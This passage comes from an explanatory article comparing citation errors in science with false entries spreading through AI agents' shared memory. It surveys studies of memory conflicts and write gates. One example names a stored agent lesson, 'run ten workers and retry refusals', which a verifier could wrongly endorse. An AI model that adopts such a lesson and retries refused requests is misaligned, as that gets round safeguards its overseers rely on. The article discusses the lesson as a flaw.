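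Seven papers also cited 12 conference-style abstracts as if they were full papers, 17 times in all. One such reference gave pages 333 to 334 of a journal volume for an abstract on page A333 of a supplement, and the full paper it implied did not exist. A reader who trusted the reference would have assumed that reviewers had examined the study's methods and data.

The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained biased citations or invented facts. One justified its research by calling the buildup an early event, although neither of its two sources had stated this as fact.

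To test how much selective citation mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which each supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. A ranking method like those used by search engines then placed five of the six critical papers among the authorities, where none had ranked before. This suggests that citation bias was enough to hide the disagreement. It does not show that the claim was false, which Greenberg did not test experimentally. The results also depend on how he interpreted the papers' wording, although a second researcher checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data.

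One of Greenberg's explanations also applies to shared memory. A negative result gives its authors little more to write about, while a positive one leads to models, reviews and new projects that cite it. Similarly, an agent that measures a limit of 60 may write one entry and move on, while agents that believe the limit is 600 keep writing plans that mention that figure. Most entries about the limit could then give the false figure, even if no agent deliberately ignored the correct one.

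Other fields show similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014) examined the citations in 51 studies of surgery to remove lung tumors. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the surgery worked was cited only twice.

### A famous number with little behind it

Tracing citations can also show that a claim is poorly supported even though it may be roughly correct. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied Greenberg's approach to two common claims, that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70 percent of the world's freshwater withdrawals. They collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that either stated one of these figures or were cited as a source for one.

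Only about 1.5 percent of the cited documents provided original data. About 80 percent of citation paths for the crop figure, and 60 percent for the water figure, ended in a document that either lacked the number or gave it without data or a source. The researchers could not obtain the documents at the end of another 11 percent of paths, so the share without support may be higher. At least six citations for the 40 percent figure were to a 2014 United Nations report that does not contain it.

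The most cited source for both figures was Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its data on irrigated grain covered only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and included values carried forward unchanged since 1995. An author who followed the citation would have found real data, but not enough to support a worldwide figure.

Puy and colleagues then estimated both shares from available models and datasets. For wheat and maize, the share grown with irrigation ranged from 18 to 50 percent, and 80 percent of the simulations gave a figure below 40 percent. For water, the range was 45 to 90 percent, but the middle 95 percent of the estimates lay between 70 and 85 percent. The water figure may be about right or somewhat low, despite its poor citations. An agent that finds no evidence behind an entry has a reason to check it, but the entry may still be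 true.

In the study, repetition sometimes removed doubt and sometimes added it. In about 9 percent of citation paths, an uncertain claim became a definite one, as when a source's "40–45%" became "40%". In about 8 percent, the claim became less certain than it was in the source.

Most authors had little reason to check these figures. Documents about other subjects usually mentioned them in the first lines of the introduction to show why the topic mattered, and the study that followed could be sound even if the figure was wrong. An agent that copies a background fact from shared memory into a plan may have just as little reason to question it, until a later agent relies on it for something important.

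### Citing papers after retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it declares the paper unreliable, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The paper normally stays online with a notice. People sometimes use the term *zombie citations* for later references that treat a retracted paper as still valid.

*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024), a systematic review, found that retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that researchers study as possible signs of disease, were cited 6,327 times after retraction. Of the 792 retracted papers with any citations, 621 were cited after retraction, six of them more than 100 times. The median number of post-retraction citations was 1 within six months of retraction and 23 within 66 months.

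About 30 percent of the 792 papers had more citations after retraction than before. The review suggested that retraction had not reduced citation, but these counts are weak evidence for that. A paper retracted within a year of publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand, and its count of later citations can only grow. Comparing retracted papers with similar papers that were not retracted would be a better test. Some authors may also have cited a retracted paper to criticize it.

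In *Post retraction citations in context*, Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017) classified 238 documents that cited retracted articles by whether the citation was positive, negative or neutral. They chose retracted articles that had received more than ten citations between January 2015 and March 2016. The vast majority of the citing documents were positive, even when the retraction was for fabricated data and the publisher's site displayed a clear notice. Choosing heavily cited articles may have made the problem look more common than it is. *Continued use of retracted papers* notes, in its summary of earlier research, that scientists seldom cite any paper in a negative tone. Positive wording is therefore partly habit, but a positive citation of fabricated data still passes the error on to the next reader.

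Authors may miss a retraction notice if they work from a PDF saved before the retraction, or copy the reference from another paper without opening the original. Some reference managers use databases of retracted papers, such as Retraction Watch's, to warn authors who have saved one, even if they never visit the publisher's site. But the software checks for the retracted paper itself, so it may not flag a review that repeats the paper's finding.

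### How closely agents resemble human readers

In both kinds of record, copies can outlast a correction. Wikipedia's editors could remove "Wilhelm", but the press stories remained and gave someone a reason to put it back, much as the log of a successful run can lead an agent to restore a deleted rule. Readers also tend to trust a convenient record even when a better source is available. Spiegel Online's writer had DPA's report, and agent C could have opened the link in A's note.

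The most obvious difference between agents and human records is speed. The invented name for the coati took almost two years to reach the British newspapers. In a shared memory, an agent can retrieve an entry seconds after another agent writes it, and a whole team can build on it overnight. By the time a person looks at the store, several rounds of later entries may already be based on the false one.

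A store can also keep far better records than a library. Greenberg had to search 766 papers for relevant statements, and Puy and colleagues could not find some of the sources they looked for. Software can record every read and write as it happens, with the time and the agent responsible. This would make the pre-2008 test easy to apply, since a query could return only entries older than the disputed one. The log does not prove that an agent used an entry it retrieved, but it leaves far fewer entries to check.

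People can remember what they did. The prankster who added "Wilhelm" to Guttenberg's name explained where it came from, and Breves recognized his own invention a year later. But after agent A's session ends, nobody can ask it how it arrived at 600, and a new agent on the same model would have to reconstruct the reason from the files.

Human readers also bring different knowledge and contacts to the same text. Some of those who doubted the Casio date, for example, went to primary sources. Agents that share a model are more likely to miss the same error, but they are easier to change together. A developer can add one instruction to every agent's prompt, and no editor has that kind of control over how journalists use Wikipedia.

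## Duplicates and contradictions in a growing store

Many agent memories keep an old entry alongside its correction, whereas readers of a corrected Wikipedia article see only the new version. An agent that finds a different rate limit adds another entry, and the next search can still return the old one. After a few months, the catalogue team's store might hold A's note, a dozen plans that repeat it, one agent's measurement of 60, and a note that gives 600 for a different type of account.

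### How old versions pile up

Near-duplicates build up because agents restate what they read or record the same discovery in different words. Outdated versions build up as the world changes, and incompatible claims appear because writers rely on different sources.

*MoM* (2026) reports that a test list of 18,332 numbered facts covers only 8,445 distinct items, such as the capital of a given country, and that 5,321 of these items change at least once. A store that kept every fact would therefore hold more outdated entries than current ones. The list comes from a benchmark about conflicting facts, so the share of outdated entries in ordinary stores may be smaller.

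The system in the paper replaces an item's old value when a new one arrives, which should leave 8,445 entries, but it ended up with 13,420. The small model that sorted the facts probably gave some items more than one name, so the system couldn't match their new values to the old ones and kept both.

### When a search returns only five entries

Suppose B searches for the supplier's limit and the store returns five entries. Four restate 600 and the fifth is about error codes. The measurement of 60 is in the store, but B never sees it. This matters because Li and colleagues found that agents nearly always repeat a false entry when they see nothing that contradicts it.

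Suppose n entries match the question about equally well, one of them is the correction, and the search returns five at random. The correction then appears with probability 5/n, which is 50 percent for ten matching entries and 10 percent for fifty. This is only a rough guide, because real searches do not rank at random. A correction that uses the words of the question may be more likely to appear, and one that records "HTTP 429 after 60 calls" may be less likely.

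Retrieving more entries, an obvious remedy, helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ways of storing memory and found that retrieving more entries improved answers to questions about long conversations but hurt agents that had to act step by step in a simulated household. Measurements on one model showed attention shifting from the task to the retrieved text as that text grew, which may explain the harm.

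### Why two entries disagree

A store may hold an older entry that gives a supplier's request limit as 600 and a newer one that gives it as 60. If the supplier cut the limit in June, the older entry is out of date and the newer one is true. If an agent misread a page, one entry was never true, and the dates do not show which. If the limit is 600 for paid accounts and 60 for free ones, both entries are true but omit the account type.

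An entry can also conflict with what the model learned in training. For example, the store may give 60 where the model learned 600 from an old manual. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models of that time on such conflicts. The models readily followed a single coherent text that contradicted their training, but when given evidence on both sides, they tended to favor the side that matched what they had learned.

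Newer models still follow the text in many cases. The twelve models that Kawada and Kellis tested often adopted wrong answers that they had rejected when asked to check them. Developers may also tell models to follow the text. MemoryAgentBench, a test of agent memory by Hu, Wang and McAuley, contains many invented facts. Its prompt, which *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reproduces, tells the model to answer only from the stored facts and not from the real world. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered 90 percent of the simpler questions correctly. This result doesn't show whether the model would trust the store without the instruction.

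Neither side deserves to win every time. Training data can be older than the entry, and the entry can be false.

### How well systems find the newest fact

MemoryAgentBench's conflict tasks cover only updates. The system reads a numbered list in which later facts contradict earlier ones, and the fact with the highest number counts as true. A *single-hop* question requires one fact, while a *multi-hop* question requires a chain of several. For example, a multi-hop question can ask for the capital of the country where a certain goalkeeper's sport began.

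Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program without a language model that keeps the newest value of each fact and follows the chains by fixed rules. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) instead used a language model to list the relevant facts, then applied the rule in a separate step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the longest list (262,000 tokens).

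| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores in the benchmark's first version (2025) | 60 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini, from the benchmark's 2026 version | 78 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, with the work split into two steps | 93 | 41 |
| Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program | 88 | 36 |

Shorter lists are easier. Across all four list lengths, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60 percent of multi-hop questions correctly, but on the longest list it got only four of the 36 that the program solved. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested six memory systems on the two shortest lists. All six scored 100 percent on single-hop questions, but their multi-hop scores were 28 to 37 percent on the shortest list and 17 to 19 percent on the next. Most of these runs used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may follow the chains better.

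Errors in the answer key account for some of the low multi-hop scores. For one question, the list first gives India's capital as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, a town in Italy. Under the benchmark's rule, newer facts replace older ones, so the answer should be Grosseto, but the key has New Delhi. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions out of 800 whose official answer could be reached only through replaced facts. On the longest list, these make up 34 of the 100 multi-hop questions, so a system that followed the rule perfectly would score only about 66.

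The rest of the errors have more than one cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran an agent that searched the list by keyword. For 496 questions, the search returned every fact the program had used, but the agent answered only 262 of them correctly. Telling a model to prefer the later fact does not help much. In a test from the benchmark's paper, GPT-4.1-mini's score with that instruction rose from 36 to 40 percent on single-hop questions and fell from 5 to 4 percent on multi-hop ones.

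Splitting the work into two steps, picking out the candidates and then applying the rule, raised single-hop scores on the longest list by 21 points with the same retrieved evidence. But when *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* changed only the step that applied the rule, those scores did not improve. Models can apparently pick the highest number once they have the candidates, but they have more trouble picking out the candidates and applying the rule in one step.

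Software can also hide outdated versions from the model. *MemTxn* (2026) changed only which versions a model could see, which raised accuracy scores by 17 to 24 points across five models. Like every result on this benchmark, the gain depends on the newest fact being defined as correct.

The rule also depends on identifying which entries are about the same thing. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini sorted facts into groups before a program chose the newest in each. It found both of the groups needed for only 34 of 100 multi-hop questions, mostly because it merged different relations into one. In the catalogue store, the same mistake would let a newer entry about the limit on products per page replace an older one about the limit on requests per minute.

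### When the date does not settle it

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested updates alongside two kinds of conflict that a newest-wins rule cannot resolve. It simulated 12 users who each talked with an assistant over about 52 sessions. Some facts changed, such as where a user lived. For facts that can't change, such as a birthplace, the user first gave the true value and a false one came up later. Some preferences depended on a condition, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. For these, the question gave the preference and asked for the condition. The researchers also added similar facts about the user's friends and relatives.

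The table shows the percentage of questions that each of six memory systems answered correctly, all using the same small GPT-5 model. The last column shows how often the right entry was among the first three that the system retrieved, averaged over the three kinds of conflict.

| System | Update | False contradiction | Condition | Right entry in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36 | 26 | 71 | 56 |
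| LangMem | 50 | 19 | 16 | 43 |
| Letta | 40 | 22 | 84 | 62 |
| MemOS | 38 | 44 | 84 | 67 |
| Mem0 | 12 | 19 | 77 | 44 |
| Memobase | 41 | 42 | 24 | 47 |

LangMem was best at updates and worst at conditions, perhaps because it treats every new value as a replacement, though the study did not test that explanation. False contradictions were the hardest kind on average. When asked directly, no system identified more than 25 percent of them as contradictions, so a system could give the right birthplace without detecting that its store contained two different ones.

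Most systems gave wrong answers mainly because the right entry was not among the three they retrieved. Retrieving five entries instead of two raised Letta's rate of finding the right one from 52 to 73 percent but barely changed Memobase's, which suggests that Memobase had lost the information earlier. LangMem, by contrast, retrieved the right entry for 78 percent of updates but answered only 50 percent correctly.

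Every system did worse when unrelated conversation made the history longer, and better without the facts about friends and relatives. Accuracy was also lower when 20 to 25 sessions separated the conflicting statements than when 5 to 10 did.

In the false contradictions, the first value is always the true one, which is unrealistic. In a real store, the second birthplace might be the user's correction of an agent's mistake. A system that learned to keep the first value of every permanent fact would do well on this test, but it would also protect A's note from correction. The test has only 12 users and about 200 questions of this kind, so small differences between systems mean little.

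### Conflicts that never reach the store

All these tests assume that both sides of a conflict reach the memory. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens before that. They used 11 legal tasks in which agents read a large set of documents and report warning signs. They planted 73 conflicts by changing a number, such as a company's revenue, in some documents but not in others. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each of three arrangements: a single agent did everything, a lead agent had the optional use of helpers called workers, or the lead had to assign all the reading to workers.

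The researchers then followed each pair of conflicting numbers from the documents to the final report. The table shows the percentage of pairs that were still present at each stage.

| Stage | Single agent | Workers optional | Workers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both numbers | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Workers reported both | – | 12.8 | 24.4 |
| Lead agent had both | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
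| Final report contained both | 18.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

Teams with required workers read the most pairs but flagged the fewest. Most of the loss came when workers reported to the lead, because they passed on both numbers for only 35 percent of the pairs they had read. A worker who reads one revenue figure has no reason to think it unusual and may leave it out of the summary.

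When one worker had read both numbers, the teams flagged 34.2 percent of the conflicts, compared with 22.5 percent for a single agent on the same conflicts. When different workers had read them, the teams flagged 10.0 percent and the single agent 18.9 percent. Even when both numbers reached the lead, it flagged only 17.1 percent of the conflicts if the numbers came from different sources, compared with 72.2 percent if they came from one source. The 17.1 percent figure rests on about 35 cases.

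A single agent lost pairs of conflicting numbers at a later point. It had both numbers in its context for half of the conflicts but mentioned both in the report for fewer than a fifth. Contradictions are hard to notice in a large amount of material, even without a handoff between agents.

Making workers optional worked best, but it is hard to tell why. The two GPT models used workers in only 9 and 10 of their 22 runs, and those workers reported both numbers in one of 146 cases for each model. Requiring workers also changed several things at once compared with the single agent, because the lead could not read the documents and each worker saw only part of them.

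These agents reported to a lead and did not write to a lasting memory, but their summaries are much like the entries an agent stores at the end of a job. If one agent reads a limit of 600 in an old manual, another reads a limit of 60 in a contract, and only the first thinks the number is worth recording, the store holds a false limit and no entry that contradicts it.

### Six rules and how they fail

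When a store holds both sides of a contradiction, a developer can choose among several rules. For each rule, the table gives a case from the catalogue example in which it fails.

| Rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Newest wins | An agent measures 60 on Monday, and another reads the old page on Tuesday and stores 600 |
| Most trusted source wins | The supplier's documentation outranks agents' tests, but it is out of date |
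| Majority wins | Three entries copied from A's note outvote one measurement |
| Supersede: archive the old entry and link it to the new one | The limit for paid accounts replaces the limit for free ones, and searches no longer show the second |
| Keep both with a flag | B has to choose a speed tonight and picks the wrong entry |
| Abstain | B stops work, although one request to the server would settle the question |

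Majority voting can fail even when no source copied another. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) simulated people whose habits appear in five sources, including a planner, self-reports and a device log. Planners and self-reports both tend to overstate exercise, so they can outvote an accurate log. A majority vote was right about 69 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for using the single source that had been most accurate for that type of question in training examples.

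A method that learned each source's typical errors did even better, scoring 80.3 percent, while the best language model scored 70.0 percent. Describing each source's bias in the prompt raised the models' scores by 0.8 to 5.9 points. In 6.8 percent of cases, no source gave exactly the right answer, so choosing among the sources could not produce it.

Abstaining helped the method that had learned the sources' errors. It answered 78.3 percent of the questions and was right on 85.3 percent of those. The language models rarely abstained, and gained less than two points from being allowed to. But the trained method learned from examples with known answers, which a team of agents seldom has for its own notes.

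Superseding an entry has the same weakness as newest-wins, and makes the result harder to notice. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicting entries between tasks, archives the older entry and links it to its replacement. In its example from MemoryAgentBench, one entry correctly states that the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin*, and a later one states that he is famous for the American cartoon *The Fairly OddParents*. The benchmark's expected answer is the cartoon, so archiving the true entry counts as success.

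Flagging a contradiction keeps the evidence. *Memanto* (Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a commercial memory product by employees of the companies behind it, argues that a system should do this instead of silently overwriting the old entry. The model that reads the flagged pair still has to handle it well. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 by giving it the exact conversations it needed, so the results did not depend on a memory system. The model handled 94.6 percent of the cases where it had to tell similar memories apart, but only 68.7 percent of those where it had to recognize that memories contradicted each other. With a real memory system supplying the memories, the best result on contradictions was 50.4 percent.

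### Conflicts with no single right answer

Some conflicts between memories have no single answer to recover. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 such conflicts for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, which fall into three groups. In the first, a preference depends on a circumstance that the user's request leaves out. In the second, a habit keeps changing back and forth, so the latest state may not last. In the third, sources disagree and nobody knows which has authority, as when a written policy sets one procedure for an insurance claim and a verbal exception allows another.

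Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria, such as whether the agent noticed the conflict and whether it asked for what it needed to know. Even when given all the relevant memories, the best of five models scored below 15 out of 20. All five were better at describing a conflict than at acting sensibly on it, and all scored lowest on asking useful questions. For the habits that swung back and forth, models reported the history accurately (about 3.5 out of 4) but then gave advice as if the present state would continue. They scored between 0.65 and 1.03 on matching their confidence to the evidence.

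Fixed rules did not suit these cases. Choosing the newest entry or the highest-ranking source always produced one definite answer, although the evidence supported none. A majority vote on the preferences was tied in 28 percent of cases, and the margin was one vote or less in 71.5 percent. A program that looked for opposing words found only 18 percent of the conflicts, because entries can conflict without containing such words.

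The memory system often removed the conflict before the model could consider it. When systems built their own entries from conversations, Letta kept the whole conflict in 91.7 percent of cases, Mem0 in 69.1, A-Mem in 47.0 and MemOS in 46.2. MemOS had the highest average accuracy in *MemConflict*, where every question had one right answer. A system may do well there partly by reducing several entries to one, which is a mistake when several should remain. Neither study tested this explanation.

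As an alternative, Yang, Xu and colleagues had the model choose an action before writing its answer. It could commit to one entry, answer conditionally, ask, check, postpone the decision or try something reversible. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o improved with this procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro got better at matching its confidence to the evidence but covered less of what the decision required. If agent B had entries for both 600 and 60, it could start at 60 requests a minute, which is safe whichever entry is right, and ask the supplier before going faster.

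## Checking a claim before it is written

A write gate checks a claim before it enters the store, whereas rules for settling contradictions apply only after both conflicting claims are stored. In the catalogue example, the gate would check agent A's note about the rate limit before agent B could read it.

A gate receives the proposed entry, the evidence its writer cites and usually some of the store's existing entries. The simplest gates only accept or reject the entry. Others can also defer the decision, keeping the entry separate until more evidence arrives, or request that evidence from the writer.

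A check can accept a false entry, which gives later readers a wrong premise, or reject a true one, which takes away information they may need. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, compared these effects by giving three models the same questions with a correct memory, a distorted one or none. The distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and the missing one by 93 to 99.5. The questions required the stored information, so the test shows the worst case for a missing entry. An agent that can look the fact up again, as B could by querying the supplier's server, loses only some time.

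Deferring a claim avoids both mistakes for a while, but an agent or a person has to return to it. Asking for evidence also takes time, and the writer's session may have ended.

### Asking a model several times

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, built a gate that asks a language model K times how strongly a source text supports a proposed fact. Each answer sₖ is a score from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The gate admits the fact if the average reaches a threshold τ:

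(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K ≥ τ.

The recommended settings are K = 5 and τ = 0.7.

The researchers tested the gate on sets in which half the claims were false, so a store that accepted everything would be 50 percent false. On short, artificial texts, the gate running on Qwen2.5-32B lowered the false share to 1.2 percent and kept every true claim. The researchers treat that result as an upper bound, because the texts were unambiguous and some of the false claims contained an outright contradiction.

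The gate did much worse on statements drawn from long conversations, where each false version changed a single detail. In a set of 50 true and 50 false statements, it kept 58 percent of the true ones, and 34.1 percent of the entries it stored were false, which works out to 29 true entries and 15 false ones. In a second set, with 41 of each, the figures imply 38 true entries and 22 false ones. Llama-3.3-70B did better on the first set, admitting 34 true statements and 8 false ones.

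The researchers made the task easier for these gates by first putting the true statements in the store they searched. Zhang and Li attribute the rejections of true statements to conversations that expressed the facts indirectly or across many turns. But those facts were also in the store, so the search may have failed to return them.

### Why asking again misses some errors

Repeated questions correct the judging model's occasional mistakes, but not mistakes it makes nearly every time. More questions bring the average closer to the model's usual opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. Suppose each answer is yes (1) or no (0), so that the gate needs at least four yeses out of five. If the model wrongly says yes to a false claim 30 percent of the time, asking five times instead of once lowers the chance of admitting the claim from 30 to 3 percent. If it says yes to another false claim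 90 percent of the time, asking five times raises the chance slightly, from 90 to 92 percent.

Asking more often had a small measured benefit. On the artificial texts, going from one question to ten lowered the share of Qwen's store that was false from 6.9 to 5.6 percent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, with five questions each time, lowered it from 5.5 to 1.2 percent.

Even a perfect judge would accept A's note, because the old documentation page fully supports it. Comparing the note with the page can't reveal that the page is wrong. Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency is only a proxy for correctness, and warn that people may mistake filtered memories for verified ones.

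### Scoring the source and archiving what fails

A gate can instead judge where an entry comes from. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, give each entry a weighted score:

S = w₁ × reputation + w₂ × novelty + w₃ × reliability.

Reputation reflects the source's past accuracy and affiliation, and whether anyone has verified it. Reliability is the source's quality class, based for example on peer review. Novelty is one minus the entry's similarity to the closest entry already in the store. Entries that score below a threshold go to an archive, which ordinary searches do not cover. The system can still move an entry into the active store if it turns out to be useful. Superseded versions of a fact also go to the archive.

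In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions from a memory store. The candidate entries were 10 correct facts and 40 false or outdated ones. With all 50 in the store, the model's accuracy averaged 13.3 percent over three runs. When the gate screened the entries first, it admitted 12 to 14 of them, including all 10 correct ones, and accuracy rose to 100 percent.

The gate was not given the correct answers, but the source information nearly revealed them, because every correct fact had a highly reputable source and every wrong one had a source of low reputation. In real stores, reputation is not guaranteed to match correctness this way. Accuracy depended less on source information in a test on 20 Wikipedia subjects, where it was 85.2 percent without a gate, 98.1 percent with one, and 96.4 percent with a gate that had no information about the sources.

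A's note could score well because it cites the supplier's own documentation and, as the first entry about the limit, is highly novel. A later agent's measurement of 60 could end up in the archive because it would have a less prestigious source and closely resemble A's note. Zhang and Li make a similar point about gates that score usefulness, since a wrong graduation year is as relevant, recent and novel as the right one.

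### Checking an entry against what the agent saw

A memory entry may claim more than its evidence supports. Liu and Zhao checked for this in 400 entries that two memory systems had written from long conversations. The cited passages did not support 42.5 percent of the entries in one collection and 51.0 percent in the other. The researchers then included up to 12 earlier passages found by keyword search. They did not count previously stored memories as independent evidence, which avoids one route to circular confirmation. The wider history supported about 60 percent of the entries that had seemed unsupported, so the problem was often that too little had been cited.

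Other entries combined true details into a claim that the history did not support. In one conversation, a user hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The stored memory was that she was building the academy with her friends' support. A check for "academy" and "supportive friends" would find both in the conversation, even though nothing there showed that she had begun building the academy or that her friends were supporting the project.

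The researchers tested gates on the 391 entries whose status they could settle. The history supported 313 of these entries and did not support the other 78. The labels came from two model assessments, with a further review where the two disagreed. People checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 96 percent of it. Three models then acted as gates in three ways. In the first, they judged each entry as a whole against its citations. In the second, they judged it as a whole against the wider history. In the third, they used the wider history and also checked each fact, relation and qualification that the entry required.

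The table converts the reported rates into numbers of entries. The last column is the unsupported share of the resulting store.

| Model and check | Supported entries admitted (of 313) | Unsupported entries admitted (of 78) | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 313 | 78 | 19.9% |
| Qwen, citations | 283 | 66 | 18.9% |
| Qwen, wider history | 282 | 63 | 18.3% |
| Qwen, wider history and detailed check | 284 | 60 | 17.4% |
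| Gemma, citations | 262 | 52 | 16.6% |
| Gemma, wider history | 304 | 60 | 16.5% |
| Gemma, wider history and detailed check | 294 | 46 | 13.5% |
| Llama, citations | 296 | 65 | 18.0% |
| Llama, wider history | 305 | 70 | 18.7% |
| Llama, wider history and detailed check | 305 | 69 | 18.4% |

With citations alone, Qwen admitted 90.4 percent of the supported entries and 84.6 percent of the unsupported ones. Of the 42 entries it rejected, 30 were supported and 12 were unsupported. Rejecting 42 entries at random would have removed about eight unsupported ones. With the detailed check, Qwen admitted 90.7 percent of the supported entries and 76.9 percent of the unsupported ones. That is six fewer unsupported entries than with citations alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

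Showing the gates more history helped them keep valid entries with incomplete citations, but Gemma and Llama also admitted more unsupported ones, perhaps partly because related facts make a wrong combination look plausible. In a separate test with evidence spread across several passages, Qwen detected 8.6 percent of invalid entries when it judged each entry as a whole and 11.4 percent with the detailed check. When the researchers replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages, acceptance of the invalid entries fell from 65–88 percent to 10 percent or less.

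Making a check more detailed can also cause it to reject valid entries. When the researchers added four requirements that they knew were true to the checks on valid entries, the admission rate hardly changed for Qwen, but it fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent for Gemma and from 97.4 to 35.5 percent for Llama. If an entry has to pass every part of a check, each extra part adds another chance of wrongly rejecting it. With an independent 90 percent chance of passing each part, a valid entry would pass all five parts of a five-part check only 59 percent of the time.

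### Keeping the verdict with the entry

Most gates discard the reasons for their decisions, so a reader can't tell an entry that barely passed from one that passed easily. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores the verdict as part of the entry.

After each task, a language model scores the run from 1 to 5 on whether the agent finished the task, the evidence is consistent, the actions were valid and the experience should apply elsewhere. It uses only information available to the agent, such as error messages and public test results. The system rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them into a reward R. If R is borderline or the scores disagree, the model reviews the run again, focusing on evidence and risks.

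The system then extracts lessons from the run and attaches the reward R, a confidence value c, a label and the time of the check to each one. A lesson becomes active, and so available to ordinary searches, if R ≥ 0.70 and c ≥ 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects it, keeps it as provisional or stores it as a warning. Later searches rank active lessons by relevance, quality, age and successful use, and lower the rank of those with conflicts or doubtful verdicts.

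The researchers compared this with a filter that used the verifier's verdict only at admission. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with Qwen-3.5-Plus, except for Mind2Web, where it shows the percentage of correct steps. ReasoningBank is an earlier memory system that draws lessons from successes and failures.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | WebArena (websites) | Mind2Web (websites) |
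|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 60.8 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 64.6 | 80.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Verdict used once | 64.8 | 81.9 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| MemGuard | 67.4 | 83.6 | 58.4 | 51.8 |

MemGuard beat the one-time filter on all four benchmarks with all four models tested, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. It also merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and archives old entries, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to stored verdicts. In a narrower comparison, a version that kept only the label and confidence value scored 0.7 to 1.5 points below the full version in four settings.

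The stored verdict can be wrong. When the researchers compared almost 52,000 judgments of whether a task was complete with the benchmarks' own results, they found that the verifier had accepted 9.3 percent of the failures as successes. In another check, they followed 60 wrongly accepted cases, and MemGuard's other rules kept 38 of them from becoming active memories.

A lesson also gets the score of the run it came from, so the lesson "run ten workers and retry refusals" could get a high score because the job on 3,000 products succeeded. The verifier judges whether an experience should apply elsewhere, but here it would have to recognize that the job was unusually small.

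### Holding a claim as pending

*Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the memory store into accepted facts, pending claims, and a history that also holds rejected claims. The system chooses one of five actions for each new claim. The last column of the table applies these actions to the catalogue team.

| Action | New claim | Existing entry | Example |
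|---|---|---|---|
| Append | Accepted | Unchanged | The store has no limit, and the supplier's current page gives 60 |
| Revise | Accepted | Moved to history | The supplier announces a cut from 600 to 60 |
| Ignore | Discarded | Unchanged | B restates a limit already in the store |
| Reject | Kept as rejected | Unchanged | An agent claims there is no limit, but the server has just enforced one |
| Defer | Kept as pending | Unchanged | An undated page gives 600 |

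Rejecting a claim and deferring it leave the same accepted facts, so a test that checks only the current fact can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore built a benchmark of 5,422 examples that specifies the correct contents of all three parts of the store after each update. During training, their method tries all five actions on the same starting store, compares each result with the correct one, and learns to prefer the actions that come closest.

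The method performed better than five others on the main measures, but it still made many errors. After a single update, the entire store matched the correct one in 66.4 percent of cases. Of the records it newly accepted or revised, 25.3 percent did not belong among the accepted facts, compared with 28.4 to 34.3 percent for the other methods. All the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so newer models might do better.

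Errors also affected later decisions. If the system misses a correction, it keeps the old value, and when the correction arrives again, it has to revise an entry it should already have changed. Every method became less accurate over 200 successive updates.

Caution also had a drawback. Mem0 accepted new information most often and had the highest share of wrongly accepted records, but it scored best on questions about updated facts, at 41.9 compared with 39.3 for the new method. Overall, the new method answered questions slightly better and gave fewer unsupported answers.

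If A's note were marked as pending, B could still find the figure of 600 but would have a reason to query the server before relying on it. This works only if B sees the label and understands it, so the label needs clear wording. Someone also has to confirm or reject pending claims, or the team ends up with a second store of unchecked claims.

### Filtering at writing or at reading

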